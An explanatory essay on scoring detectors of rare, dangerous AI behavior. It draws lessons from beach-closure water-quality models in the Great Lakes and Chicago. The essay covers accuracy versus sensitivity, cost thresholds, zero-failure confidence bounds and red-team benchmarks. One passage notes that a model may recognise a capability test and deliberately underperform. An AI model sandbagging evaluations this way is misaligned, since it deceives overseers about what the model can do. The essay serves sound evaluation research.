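# Evaluation metrics for rare, dangerous AI behavior, with lessons from beach-closure models

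## The two kinds of error and why rarity distorts a score

Evaluation metrics for dangerous AI behavior are the numbers that developers, regulators and outside testers use to judge whether an AI system can do serious harm, how often it does, and how reliably a monitoring tool detects it. Most of this behavior is rare. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and software agents, can handle a huge number of ordinary requests before it helps someone plan an attack or deletes files nobody asked it to touch.

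Rare per request is not the same as rare in total. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that events almost impossible to observe while a developer tests a model will happen with some regularity once the public uses it. The arithmetic is simple, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) writes it out: the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the chance of failure on each. Take a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries. A test of 1,000 queries will come out clean 99 times in 100, while ten million queries from the public will produce about 100 failures. (The formula treats queries as independent and conditions as fixed, which stops being true once attackers start passing around a trick that works.)

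Rarity also distorts the most natural score, an average over all episodes. If 999 episodes in 1,000 are harmless, that average almost entirely measures performance on the harmless ones, so a system can score very well and still get every dangerous case wrong.

The people who decide whether to close a beach have faced a version of this problem in about two decades of using computer predictions, and they have left good public records of the results.

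### Beaches as a record of warnings

Health agencies want to know whether water carries pathogens from sewage or animal waste. Pathogens are hard to measure directly, so laboratories count indicator bacteria, mainly *E. coli* and enterococci, whose presence suggests fecal contamination. A sample with a count above the legal or advisory limit, which varies from place to place, is called an exceedance. Growing the bacteria takes at least 18 to 24 hours. *Knowledge and Gaps in Developing Microbial Criteria for Inland Recreational Waters* points out that a beach manager therefore works with information that is a day old at best, and the water may have changed in the meantime.

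A manager can act on that old result, judging today's water by the most recent laboratory count. This is called the persistence method. The alternative is a nowcast, a statistical estimate of today's water quality from conditions measured this morning, such as rainfall, wave height and the cloudiness of the water. *Models for Predicting Beach Water Quality*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recommends such models for same-day notices, alongside sampling. The persistence method is the baseline they have to beat. Francy, Brady and colleagues (2013) used it as the baseline in *Developing and Implementing Predictive Models for Estimating Recreational Water Quality*, where they tested 42 Great Lakes models on a new season of data.

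The persistence method is a weak baseline. *Real-Time Assessments of Water Quality* (2019), a US Geological Survey fact sheet, reports that at Huntington Beach in Ohio between 2006 and 2018, the nowcast was right 84.3 percent of the time and the persistence method 74.5 percent. The gap was much wider when the water was over the limit. The nowcast flagged 62.7 percent of exceedances and the persistence method 28.4 percent.

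Together, those percentages imply that exceedances made up a little over 18 percent of the samples, so a permanent sign declaring the water safe would have been right about 81 percent of the time. That is more accurate than the persistence method and within about three percentage points of the nowcast, even though the sign would never have warned swimmers about unsafe water.

Other cities have seen similar results from old samples. *Monitoring urban beaches with qPCR vs. culture measures of fecal indicator bacteria* compared day-old cultures at Chicago beaches with a rapid same-day DNA test. The cultures agreed with the DNA test 71.3 percent of the time, but they would have led to 13 correct advisories and 32 failures to warn. *Same-day Enterococcus qPCR results of recreational water quality at two Toronto beaches* found that delayed results left one beach wrongly posted or wrongly open 40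 percent of the time in the 2021 season, and the other 30 percent.

Economists have also tried to estimate what errors in beach closures cost. Rabinovici, Bernknopf and colleagues (2004), in *Economic and health risk trade-offs of swim closures*, studied a Lake Michigan beach that the authorities had closed unnecessarily on 14 of 118 monitored summer days. A typical closure cost would-be swimmers a net $1,274 to $37,030 a day. Days when the beach stayed open despite high bacteria counts were also common, but did relatively little economic harm. USGS, by contrast, calls the share of exceedances caught the most important statistic from a public health standpoint. Which error is worse therefore depends on whether we measure exposure to contaminated water or what swimmers gain and lose overall.

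The biggest advantage beach-closure forecasters have over AI evaluators is laboratory testing. A day after each decision, a count of indicator bacteria shows whether the water was over the limit. The count is a proxy, since these bacteria can persist or regrow in sand and sediment where human viruses do not multiply. But it comes from outside the model and covers days without a warning as well as days with one.

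### The four outcomes and the scores built on them

A case is either dangerous or safe, and a detector either warns or stays silent. That makes four outcomes:

- A true positive is a warning about a dangerous case.
- A false negative, or miss, is silence about a dangerous case.
- A false positive, or false alarm, is a warning about a safe case.
- A true negative is silence about a safe case.

All the basic scores come from these four counts. Suppose an AI agent works through 1,000 episodes, of which 10 are dangerous. The base rate, which is the share of episodes that are dangerous, is 1 percent. Detector A never raises an alarm. Detector B catches 8 of the 10 dangerous episodes and raises 50 false alarms.

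| Measure | Definition | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | Dangerous, flagged | 0 | 8 |
| Misses | Dangerous, unflagged | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | Safe, flagged | 0 | 50 |
| True negatives | Safe, unflagged | 990 | 940 |
| Accuracy | Correct share of all cases | 99% | 94.8% |
| Sensitivity | Flagged share of dangerous cases | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | Unflagged share of safe cases | 100% | 94.9% |
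| False-positive rate | Flagged share of safe cases (one minus specificity) | 0% | 5.1% |
| Precision | Dangerous share of flagged cases | undefined | 13.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 87.5% |

Detector A, which does nothing, scores more than four points higher on accuracy than detector B. This is because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, and A makes 10 errors while B makes 52.

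If a false alarm has a weight of 1 and a miss has a weight of *r*, detector A's errors total 10*r* and detector B's total 2*r* + 50. B is therefore better when 8*r* is more than 50, or when *r* exceeds 6.25. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, B is better once a miss is worse than losing about an hour of that time. Most of the harms that worry AI developers are much worse than that.

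Nineteenth-century tornado forecasting shows how accuracy can mislead when events are rare. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published a set of tornado forecasts that were 96.6 percent correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how G. K. Gilbert pointed out within two months that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been 98.2 percent correct. Tornadoes had occurred on 51 of those occasions. Finley had forecast 28 of them and missed 23, a sensitivity of 55 percent. He had also issued 72 false alarms, so his precision was 28 percent. Accuracy overstated this record, which was respectable for 1884, yet also ranked it below never forecasting a tornado.

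The same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed using sensitivity minus the false-positive rate instead. Finley scores 0.523 on this measure, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on a different scale (doubling it and subtracting one gives Peirce's score), and it fixes the worst of the problem, as the table shows for detector A. But it also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. With 10 dangerous cases and 990 safe ones, one extra miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 extra false alarms. That weighting might be sensible for some dangers, but nobody chose it; it follows from the makeup of the test set.

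Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the base rate. It can't carry over from one population to another the way sensitivity and specificity can when the dangerous cases look alike in both populations and the safe cases do too. If we move detector B, unchanged, to a setting where only 1 episode in 10,000 is dangerous, a million episodes will contain 100 dangerous ones. B will catch 80 of them and raise 50,500 false alarms, so its precision will drop from 13.8 percent to 0.16 percent, and reviewers will have to read more than 600 warnings to find each real danger. On a test set where a tenth of the cases are dangerous, the same detector has a precision of 64 percent, so readers need to know what population a precision figure came from.

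When a condition is very rare, a test's precision depends far more on its false-positive rate than on its sensitivity. *The First Positive* works through a medical example with a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. A test with perfect sensitivity and no false positives has a precision of 100 percent. If it wrongly flags just 1 healthy person in 13,000, precision falls to 4.9 percent, because screening 250,000 people now produces about 19 false positives along with the one true case. Also cutting sensitivity from 100 to 90 percent lowers precision only slightly further, from 4.9 to 4.5 percent.

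Every score in the table is calculated at one decision threshold, the predicted probability or score at which the detector issues a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use and can hide bad performance at very low false-positive rates.

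### Choosing when to warn

The costs of the two errors determine where the threshold should go. Suppose a detector gives a case a probability *q* of being dangerous. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm and C_FN for the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A warning turns out wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP. Silence has an expected cost of *q* × C_FN. Warning is the cheaper choice when

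*q* × C_FN > (1 − *q*) × C_FP,

and solving for *q* gives the rule: warn when

*q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general version, in which correct decisions can also carry a penalty. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent, and the detector should warn even about cases that are almost certainly harmless. For the same reason, in Elkan's example, a bank holds up a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

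At the break-even ratio of 6.25 from the example above, the formula gives a threshold of 13.8 percent, which equals detector B's precision. The two match because a batch of warnings does more good than harm when the share that are real exceeds the threshold.

Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, so they behave as though the threshold were 0.5. Elkan describes how, when one class is rare, a widely used method for building decision trees often prunes the whole tree to a single node that assigns every case to the common class, so training produces the same classifier as detector A.

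The formula assumes that the detector is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the cases it rates at 10 percent really is dangerous. Many detectors are not calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a popular type, tend to rank cases in the right order but give probabilities much too close to 0 or 1. Such a detector could have an excellent AUC, which depends only on the ranking, and still make bad decisions at a threshold taken from the formula. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) says a main reason to calibrate is that users can then adjust the decision rule to new costs by simple arithmetic. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds that a fixed cost threshold on overconfident probabilities does not guarantee any particular error rate. It also objects that the rule forces a decision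 on every case, when it may be better to pass doubtful cases to a person.

A change in the base rate also breaks calibration, but the correction is simple. Suppose a team trains a detector on equal numbers of dangerous and safe episodes, and the detector gives a new episode a 90 percent chance of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. In real use only 1 episode in 100 is dangerous, so the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of the 1 to 1 in training. Multiplying 9 by 1/99 gives odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 percent. Elkan proves the general formula, assuming that dangerous episodes look the same in training and in real use, and that safe episodes do too. Attackers who adapt to a detector will violate that assumption.

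Data alone can't determine the cost ratio between the two kinds of error. Estimates of what a Lake Michigan beach closure costs swimmers ranged from $1,274 to $37,030 a day, a factor of 29, depending entirely on the value assumptions. If economists can't price a lost swim more precisely than that, nobody should expect a precise figure for the cost of an AI model helping with a weapon. People have to agree on a ratio, or at least a range, and write it down before they see the results.

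### What zero failures can rule out

Many safety tests end with no failures at all, and a report of zero is easy to read as a rate of zero. The data support something weaker. Let *p* be the true failure rate and suppose the tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that every one comes out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the highest *p* that would still give a clean run 5 percent of the time:

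(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to fellow surgeons for samples larger than 30. Some surgeons were then claiming zero deaths for new keyhole operations.

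Three hundred clean trials therefore exclude only failure rates above about 1 percent. A rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 10,000 failures over a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a tester can't determine that from these trials. To exclude a rate of one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean trials. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this problem as direct evaluation losing resolution when severe behavior is rare.

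*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the calculation to public safety benchmarks. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures.) AdvBench is a widely used collection of 520 harmful prompts. If a model handles all of them safely, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass all 520 prompts 59.4 percent of the time.

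Kaur rightly does not conclude that clean results are worthless. If the question is whether a model fails 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower rate. Even one failure favors the lower rate, because the higher one predicts about five. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1 percent or 0.05 percent, a clean result is very weak evidence for the lower rate, while a single failure favors the higher rate and provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

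A regulator who starts from even odds, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should want the evidence to shift those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that a shift of that size toward a harm rate of 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent takes 915 clean prompts, or 92,097 if both rates are a hundred times smaller.

All of this leans on the word "independent". Test writers often produce prompts in families, by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its siblings. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred prompts then carry roughly the information of 88, and the bound rises from 1 percent to something like 3.4 percent.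 (This is a rough adjustment, as Kaur acknowledges, and a proper statistical model of the clustering is better.)

The bound also applies only to queries like those in the test. If real users ask for things the test prompts don't cover, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, and running more trials of the same kind won't change that.

### What counts as a miss

So far, a "miss" has meant that a detector failed to flag a dangerous case. AI evaluations measure at least two other things, and "miss" means something different for each.

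A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model that knows how to talk somebody through building a bioweapon but always declines to do so still has the capability. A miss occurs when testers wrongly conclude that the model as a whole lacks an ability. They may have prompted it badly or withheld useful tools, or the model may have recognized the test and underperformed. One reproducible success shows that the model has the ability, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that current tests are not sufficient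 to rule out a given harmful capability or behavior.

A misbehavior evaluation measures how often a model does something harmful or forbidden. Researchers call the underlying tendency a propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that propensity is largely decoupled from general capability, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that methods for measuring propensity are less developed because the field has concentrated on capabilities. A misbehavior evaluation reports a rate or an upper bound on it, and a miss is a reported value below the true rate.

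Such a rate needs a unit, such as prompts or answers, which developers do not always make clear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which counted 4 problem prompts out of 328. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the report does not give the share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so that share is the rate that matters to them. It depends on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to the query shows the unwanted behavior, which can differ enormously from one query to the next.

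For a detector, a miss is a harmful episode that it fails to flag, and the beach scores apply almost unchanged. Sensitivity doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves, however, so estimating how many harmful episodes go undetected requires both the detector's sensitivity and the model's rate of misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, a million uses will contain about 100 harmful episodes, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80 percent will miss about 20. If the true rate is ten times what the misbehavior evaluation estimated, the detector will miss about 200, even though its sensitivity is still 80 percent.

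## Great Lakes beach predictions: separate goals for missed and false warnings

In 2012 the US Geological Survey (USGS) and its local and state partners tested 42 beach models on data from a summer that had not been used to build them. Francy and colleagues published the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and true negatives at every beach, so anyone can recompute the scores. They also set separate goals for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, which makes it harder to overlook a bad score on one because of a good score on another.

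### From muddy water to a warning

Several mornings a week during the season, local staff took a water sample for the laboratory and noted whatever they could measure quickly, such as the water's cloudiness (turbidity), the height of the waves and the number of birds. Airports, buoys and gauges supplied rainfall, wind and lake levels. Most of the models are linear regressions of the form

log₁₀(*E. coli* count) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …,

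where each *x* is one of the morning's measurements and each *b* is a weight fitted to earlier summers. The logarithm keeps a few enormous counts from dominating the fit, since counts ran from below 1 to 13,000 per 100 milliliters.

Each beach had its own equation. Turbidity appeared in 79 percent of them, the change in lake level over 24 hours in 35 percent, and wave height measured with a rod in 33 percent. The equations fit the data loosely. The median model explained 43 percent of the variation in the log-transformed counts, and the weakest explained 22 percent.

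The limit was 235 colony-forming units per 100 milliliters in most of the states and 300 in Michigan. Managers in Illinois issued a warning when the predicted count reached the limit. Elsewhere the software calculated the probability that the count would exceed the limit, and managers issued a warning when that probability was above a chosen threshold. The threshold was 50 percent at nearly all the Wisconsin beaches. In Michigan, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania it ranged from 15 to 45 percent, with a median of 28 percent.

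The Illinois rule is also roughly a 50 percent threshold, because a prediction at the limit is about as likely to be too high as too low. Under the formula from the previous section, a 50 percent threshold implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and a 28 percent threshold implies that a miss is about 2.6 times as bad. But nobody seems to have set a threshold by first deciding how bad each error is. Outside Illinois and Wisconsin, the modelers looked for the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on past data while keeping some balance between the two errors.

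### What 42 models achieved

The goals were an accuracy of at least 80 percent, a sensitivity of at least 50 percent, a specificity of at least 85 percent, and a gain of at least 5 percentage points over the persistence method. Of the 42 models, 24 achieved that gain in accuracy. The table shows how many beaches met each of the other goals. Its last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the results for a permanent sign declaring the water safe.

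| Goal | Models | Persistence method | Permanent "safe" sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 80% or more | 28 | 17 | 32 |
| Sensitivity of 50% or more | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Specificity of 85% or more | 34 | 25 | 42 |

The sign meets the accuracy goal at 32 of the 42 beaches, more than the models do, because the water at those beaches was over the limit on fewer than a fifth of the sampled days.

The totals alone show that many models passed on accuracy and failed on sensitivity. Even if all 17 models that met the sensitivity goal were among the 28 that met the accuracy goal, 11 would be left over. The beach-by-beach counts put the real number at 16. Two of those beaches had no exceedances in 2012 and so gave their models nothing to catch. At the other 14, the model missed more than half of the exceedances and still counted as a success on accuracy. Only 12 models met all three goals in the table.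 (The report's closing summary prints slightly different totals, but the detailed counts match the ones in its abstract.)

Across all the beaches, there were 2,994 predictions and 478 exceedances. The models caught 219 of the exceedances, or 46 percent. This was a real improvement on the persistence method that most beaches were using, which caught 31 percent on a slightly different set of days. Yet the models' pooled accuracy was 83.4 percent, lower than the 84.0 percent they would have scored by never issuing a warning.

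Four beaches show how differently a model can earn a similar score:

| Beach | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of never warning | Exceedances caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Evanston, Illinois | 96.9% | 96.9% | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Vermilion West, Ohio | 82.7% | 80.8% | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Edgewater, Cleveland, Ohio | 81.7% | 87.0% | 9 of 15 | 15 |
| Ontario, Rochester, New York | 77.0% | 67.8% | 18 of 28 | 10 |

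The Lee model never issued a warning in 2012. It still beat the persistence method by 5.7 points, because the persistence method also missed every exceedance and raised a few false alarms. The Lee model therefore met the goals for accuracy, specificity and improvement over persistence. Another Evanston model, at Greenwood Beach, also issued no warnings and missed four exceedances. The sensitivity goal was the only one that either model failed.

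At Vermilion West, the model caught 19 of 26 exceedances in the data used to build it but only 1 of 10 in the new season. Its accuracy fell only from 86.2 to 82.7 percent, so accuracy alone would have hidden the decline. Many other models weakened in the same way. Of the 34 models outside Illinois, 33 reached a sensitivity of 50 percent on their own building data, but only 17 did so in 2012. Francy and colleagues point to an unusually dry summer across much of the region. That is a reasonable explanation, but a warning system also has to work in weather that was missing from the data used to build it.

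The Ontario model failed the accuracy and specificity goals, but it caught 18 of 28 exceedances, while the persistence method caught 11. The agencies planned to put it into public use in 2013 and sent the Lee model back for refinement. I think most swimmers would endorse both decisions, although judging the models by accuracy would have led to the opposite ones.

Chicago, by contrast, kept its nowcasts running although none of its five models met the sensitivity goal.

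The sensitivity figures are also the least certain numbers in the study. At 20 of the 42 beaches, they are based on fewer than ten exceedances. The model for Evans Town Park in New York has a sensitivity of 100 percent because it caught all three exceedances there, but a model with a true sensitivity of 50 percent would do the same one time in eight. The specificity figure for that beach is more certain because it is based on 82 safe days.

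### Why half was enough

A model could miss half of all exceedances and still meet the sensitivity goal, while the specificity goal allowed false alarms on only 15 percent of safe days. In a season of 100 sampled days with 16 exceedances, about the average rate in the study, a model could miss 8 of them, raise 12 false alarms, and still meet both goals. Francy and colleagues adopt the goals "for the purposes of this report" and give no reason for the numbers.

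The most likely explanation is that the goals reflect what a good model could already do. The public nowcast at Huntington Beach, near Cleveland, began in 2006. Through 2011, its accuracy was 84.2 percent, its sensitivity 54.9 percent and its specificity 89.6 percent. Each goal is four or five points below the matching Huntington figure. This is an inference, but it fits better than any explanation based on how many sick swimmers are acceptable, which the report doesn't cover.

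There is a decent case for setting the goal this way. The alternative at most beaches was the persistence method, which met the sensitivity goal at only four of them, so a model that caught half the exceedances would usually have been an improvement. Only six models would have met a stricter goal of 80 percent sensitivity in 2012, and three of those had three or fewer exceedances to catch. Of the other three, one raised false alarms on roughly a third of safe days and another on roughly three-fifths. The last, at Red Arrow Park in Wisconsin, caught 13 of 16 exceedances with 7 false alarms.

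A goal based on past performance shows whether a model is competitive, not whether it is safe enough, and it should rise as models improve. Huntington's model did improve. The higher sensitivity that USGS reports for 2006 to 2018 implies that the model caught about two-thirds of exceedances from 2012 onward. Specificity barely changed, at 89.2 percent, so the model did not catch more exceedances by warning indiscriminately. By 2019 the public could check nowcasts for 25 beaches.

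### The beaches with too few bad days

A regression needs examples of the event it predicts, and at some beaches the water rarely exceeds the *E. coli* limit. Francy, Stelzer and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive Models for Escherichia coli Concentrations at Inland Lake Beaches*, sampled 22 sites on eight Ohio lakes. They built models for 13 and left out seven as poor candidates because the water there exceeded the limit 5 percent of the time or less.

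The decision is hard to fault statistically. The seven sites had about nine exceedances between them in roughly 500 days of sampling, and four had none. But a rare exceedance could still be severe. At Atwood Cove, one of the seven, the highest count was at least ten times the limit.

Nor does the persistence method help much at such a place. It can catch an exceedance only if the previous sample was also over the limit, so it misses the first bad day of every episode, and an isolated bad day is all first day. The sites with the rarest exceedances therefore had no model and a fallback that was nearly useless for them. (They also had few exceedances to miss, and an agency with a limited budget could sensibly spend it elsewhere.)

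Models built for sites just above the cutoff can still perform poorly. The model for the campers' beach at Alum Creek caught six of seven exceedances in the data used to build it. In 2012 it caught none of three, yet its accuracy was 91.8 percent. Four of the nine sites tested that year had two or fewer exceedances, too few to judge their models. The models did clearly better than persistence at three sites, all of which had at least eight exceedances. At one of these, Buck Creek North, the model's sensitivity was 62.5 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for persistence.

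The inland study also found a weakness in the laboratory results used to score the models. On 30 days at Alum Creek in 2011, staff sampled in the afternoon as well as the morning. Eight of the ten exceedances they found appeared in the afternoon sample but not in the morning one. More people swam in the afternoon, and they may have shed bacteria or stirred it up from the bottom. A model scored only against morning samples could have perfect sensitivity and still fail to warn afternoon swimmers that the water is over the limit.

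### What the two errors cost swimmers

None of these goals specifies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Across the 42 Great Lakes beaches, the models caught a total of 219 exceedances and raised 237 false alarms. Using them was better than never warning if the benefit of catching one exceedance outweighed the harm of about 1.1 false alarms. A public health official would probably accept that tradeoff without hesitation.

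Rabinovici and colleagues found that a typical closure of a Lake Michigan beach left would-be swimmers worse off overall, even at the low end of the estimates. They weighed the swimming that people lost against the illness they avoided, using water-quality and visitor records from 1998 to 2001. Their cost estimates came from benefit transfer, a method that takes values estimated elsewhere, such as what a day's swimming is worth to a visitor, and applies them to a new place.

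On its own terms, then, the study supports closing beaches less readily. It also contradicts the simple cost formula's assumption that correct decisions cost nothing, because even a justified closure takes away a day at the beach. If swimmers value that day more than avoiding the illness the closure prevents, closing makes them worse off even when the water is over the limit, and improving the model's sensitivity won't change that.

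The study also estimates that a policy applied every day without error, catching every exceedance, would prevent only about 42 percent of predicted illnesses. The rest would presumably come from days when the water was within the limit.

The study doesn't settle the question of asymmetry. Its conclusions were sensitive to how much swimmers value access to the water and how they feel about the risk of getting sick. The net loss covers only would-be swimmers, leaving out people who catch infections from them and businesses that lose customers. A typical closure is also a poor guide to the day after a sewage spill, when illness could be much more common or more severe. Finally, the closures in the study relied on day-old samples, which made some of them unnecessary. A more precise warning system would waste fewer swimming days, so the net loss from its typical closure should be smaller.

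*Cost of recreating in polluted water estimated at $2.9 billion nationwide!* (2018), from the ocean-protection group Surfrider, reports a university study of what illness from swimming, boating and fishing in polluted water costs the United States. That total includes illnesses that no beach closure would have prevented, so it can't be divided by the number of missed exceedances to get the cost of a miss.

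The cost of a false alarm also varies. Palm-Forster, Lupi and Chen compared two ways of estimating what swimmers lose when Lake Erie beaches close. For a single beach with known visitor numbers, the methods gave similar answers. When many beaches closed at once, the estimates differed by up to 106 percent, because the simpler method didn't account for the loss of alternative beaches. Swimmers can go to the next beach after a single false alarm, but not when a model error closes the whole shore.

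## Chicago: 93 percent accuracy with most unsafe days missed

Chicago's nowcasts stayed in use after 2012 and kept missing most unsafe days. In 2015 the city's beaches had about 200 exceedances, and the model predicted 14 of them. City data scientists and volunteers then built a replacement and ran it through the summer of 2017. Lucius, Rose and colleagues (2018) report in *Predicting E. coli concentrations using limited qPCR deployments at Chicago beaches* that sensitivity rose from 3.4 to 11.2 percent at the beaches the new model predicted. Accuracy stayed near 93 percent, slightly below what predicting "safe" every day would have achieved.

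### The older model and its replacement

Lucius and colleagues call the older system a "prior-day" model and say it combined the previous day's laboratory count with that morning's weather and water conditions. However, *Predictive Modeling in Chicago* (Nevers and Daley, 2014), by the model's builders at USGS and the Chicago Park District, lists inputs for 2013 that include sunlight, rainfall, wind and wave height but no laboratory count. The City of Chicago's *Beach Swim Advisories*, which records the model's predictions before 2017, also lists only weather stations and lake buoys as data sources. Day-old bacteria counts may therefore not have been the older model's main problem.

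A likelier problem is that the formulas fit the data poorly. According to *Prototypic automated continuous recreational water quality monitoring of nine Chicago beaches* (2016), the formulas explained between 10 and 39 percent of the variation in *E. coli* in 2011 and 2012. A regression that explains so little makes most of its predictions close to the average, so it will seldom predict a count as high as 235, the level at which Chicago issued an advisory, even on days when the real count is far higher.

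Nevers and Daley compared the 2013 results of the model and the persistence method at nine beaches. The model was more accurate at eight of them, but the persistence method caught a larger share of exceedances at six. At Oak Street Beach, the model was 97 percent accurate but caught no exceedances.

The team's replacement was designed to test a few beaches each morning and predict bacteria levels at the others from those results. City records showed that when bacteria rise at one Chicago beach, they often rise at others the same day but seldom stay high until the next. Rapid DNA tests return a result in three or four hours, but they cost two to five times as much as a culture.

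The 2017 pilot used rapid tests from five beaches: Calumet, Rainbow, South Shore, 63rd Street and Montrose. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used the results to estimate *E. coli* levels at 15 other beaches. The team's software posted the predictions around noon, within about five minutes of the test results.

The Park District did not use the predictions to issue advisories. It had just approved a $500,000 contract that brought rapid testing to all its beaches that summer (Thornton, 2017, *The Clear Water Project*). The testing made the pilot unusually easy to score, because nearly every beach with a prediction also had a test result from the same morning.

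### The counts behind the percentages

*2017 Results*, a page in the city's public project records, gives the four counts for each year. They cover 14 beaches because the Park District did not test Juneway Beach in 2017. Each case is a beach-day, or one beach on one day. The AUC figures in the table come from Lucius and colleagues, and the other scores are calculated from the counts.

| | 2015, older model | 2016, older model | 2017, pilot |
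|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe beach-days caught | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Unsafe beach-days missed | 91 | 52 | 71 |
| False alarms | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Safe beach-days left unflagged | 886 | 825 | 1,186 |
| Specificity | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity | 3.2% | 3.7% | 11.2% |
| Precision | 17.6% | 16.7% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.4% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy of never warning | 90.5% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| AUC | 0.655 | 0.644 | 0.753 |
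| Matthews correlation | 0.037 | 0.052 | 0.142 |

In 2017 the pilot made 95 errors: 71 misses and 24 false alarms. Never warning would have led to 80 errors, one for each unsafe beach-day, and an accuracy of 93.8 percent. The older model was also less accurate than never warning in both of its years.

The pilot caught nine unsafe beach-days and raised 24 false alarms, so it was still better than never warning if a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. For the older model, that threshold was 4.7 in 2015 and 5 in 2016.

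The last row of the table, the Matthews correlation, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no questions: whether the model warned, and whether the water was unsafe. With TP for true positives, TN for true negatives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

For 2017 this gives (9 × 1,186 − 24 × 71) / √(33 × 80 × 1,210 × 1,257) = 8,970 / 63,367 ≈ 0.142. A perfect model scores 1, a model whose warnings are unrelated to water quality scores 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1. A model that never warns gets zero divided by zero, so its score is undefined.

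The Matthews correlation coefficient is the square root of the product of two differences, when both are positive. The first is Peirce's score, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which was 0.093 for the pilot. The second is how much more often the water was unsafe after a warning (27.3 percent of the time) than without one (5.6 percent), a difference of 0.216. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the coefficient because a high score requires good results in all four counts. But it depends on the base rate, and like balanced accuracy, it weights the two kinds of error without regard to how much harm each one does.

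### Which scores showed the improvement

Sensitivity, precision, AUC and the Matthews correlation all rose clearly in 2017, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points from 2016, and specificity fell too. Anyone who tracked only accuracy and specificity would have missed the new approach's gains.

The older model's accuracy also rose by 3.6 points between 2015 and 2016 without a real improvement in detection. It caught 3 of 94 unsafe beach-days in the first year and 2 of 54 in the second. The water was cleaner in 2016, and unsafe beach-days fell from 9.5 to 6.1 percent of the total, so a model that never warned would have gained almost as much accuracy.

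AUC reflected the improvement but made the pilot look better than it was in use. The pilot's AUC was a respectable 0.753, but at the threshold the team chose, it missed 89 percent of unsafe beach-days. Lucius and colleagues also tried a version that added rainfall, sunlight, wind and lake levels to the rapid tests. Its AUC was almost the same, at 0.738, but its sensitivity was only 6 percent and its Matthews correlation was 0.044.

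Nine catches is a small number to base a comparison on. If the beach-days were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the pilot's sensitivity would run from about 6 to 20 percent. But the method relies on beaches becoming unsafe at the same time, so the beach-days are probably not independent and the real uncertainty is wider.

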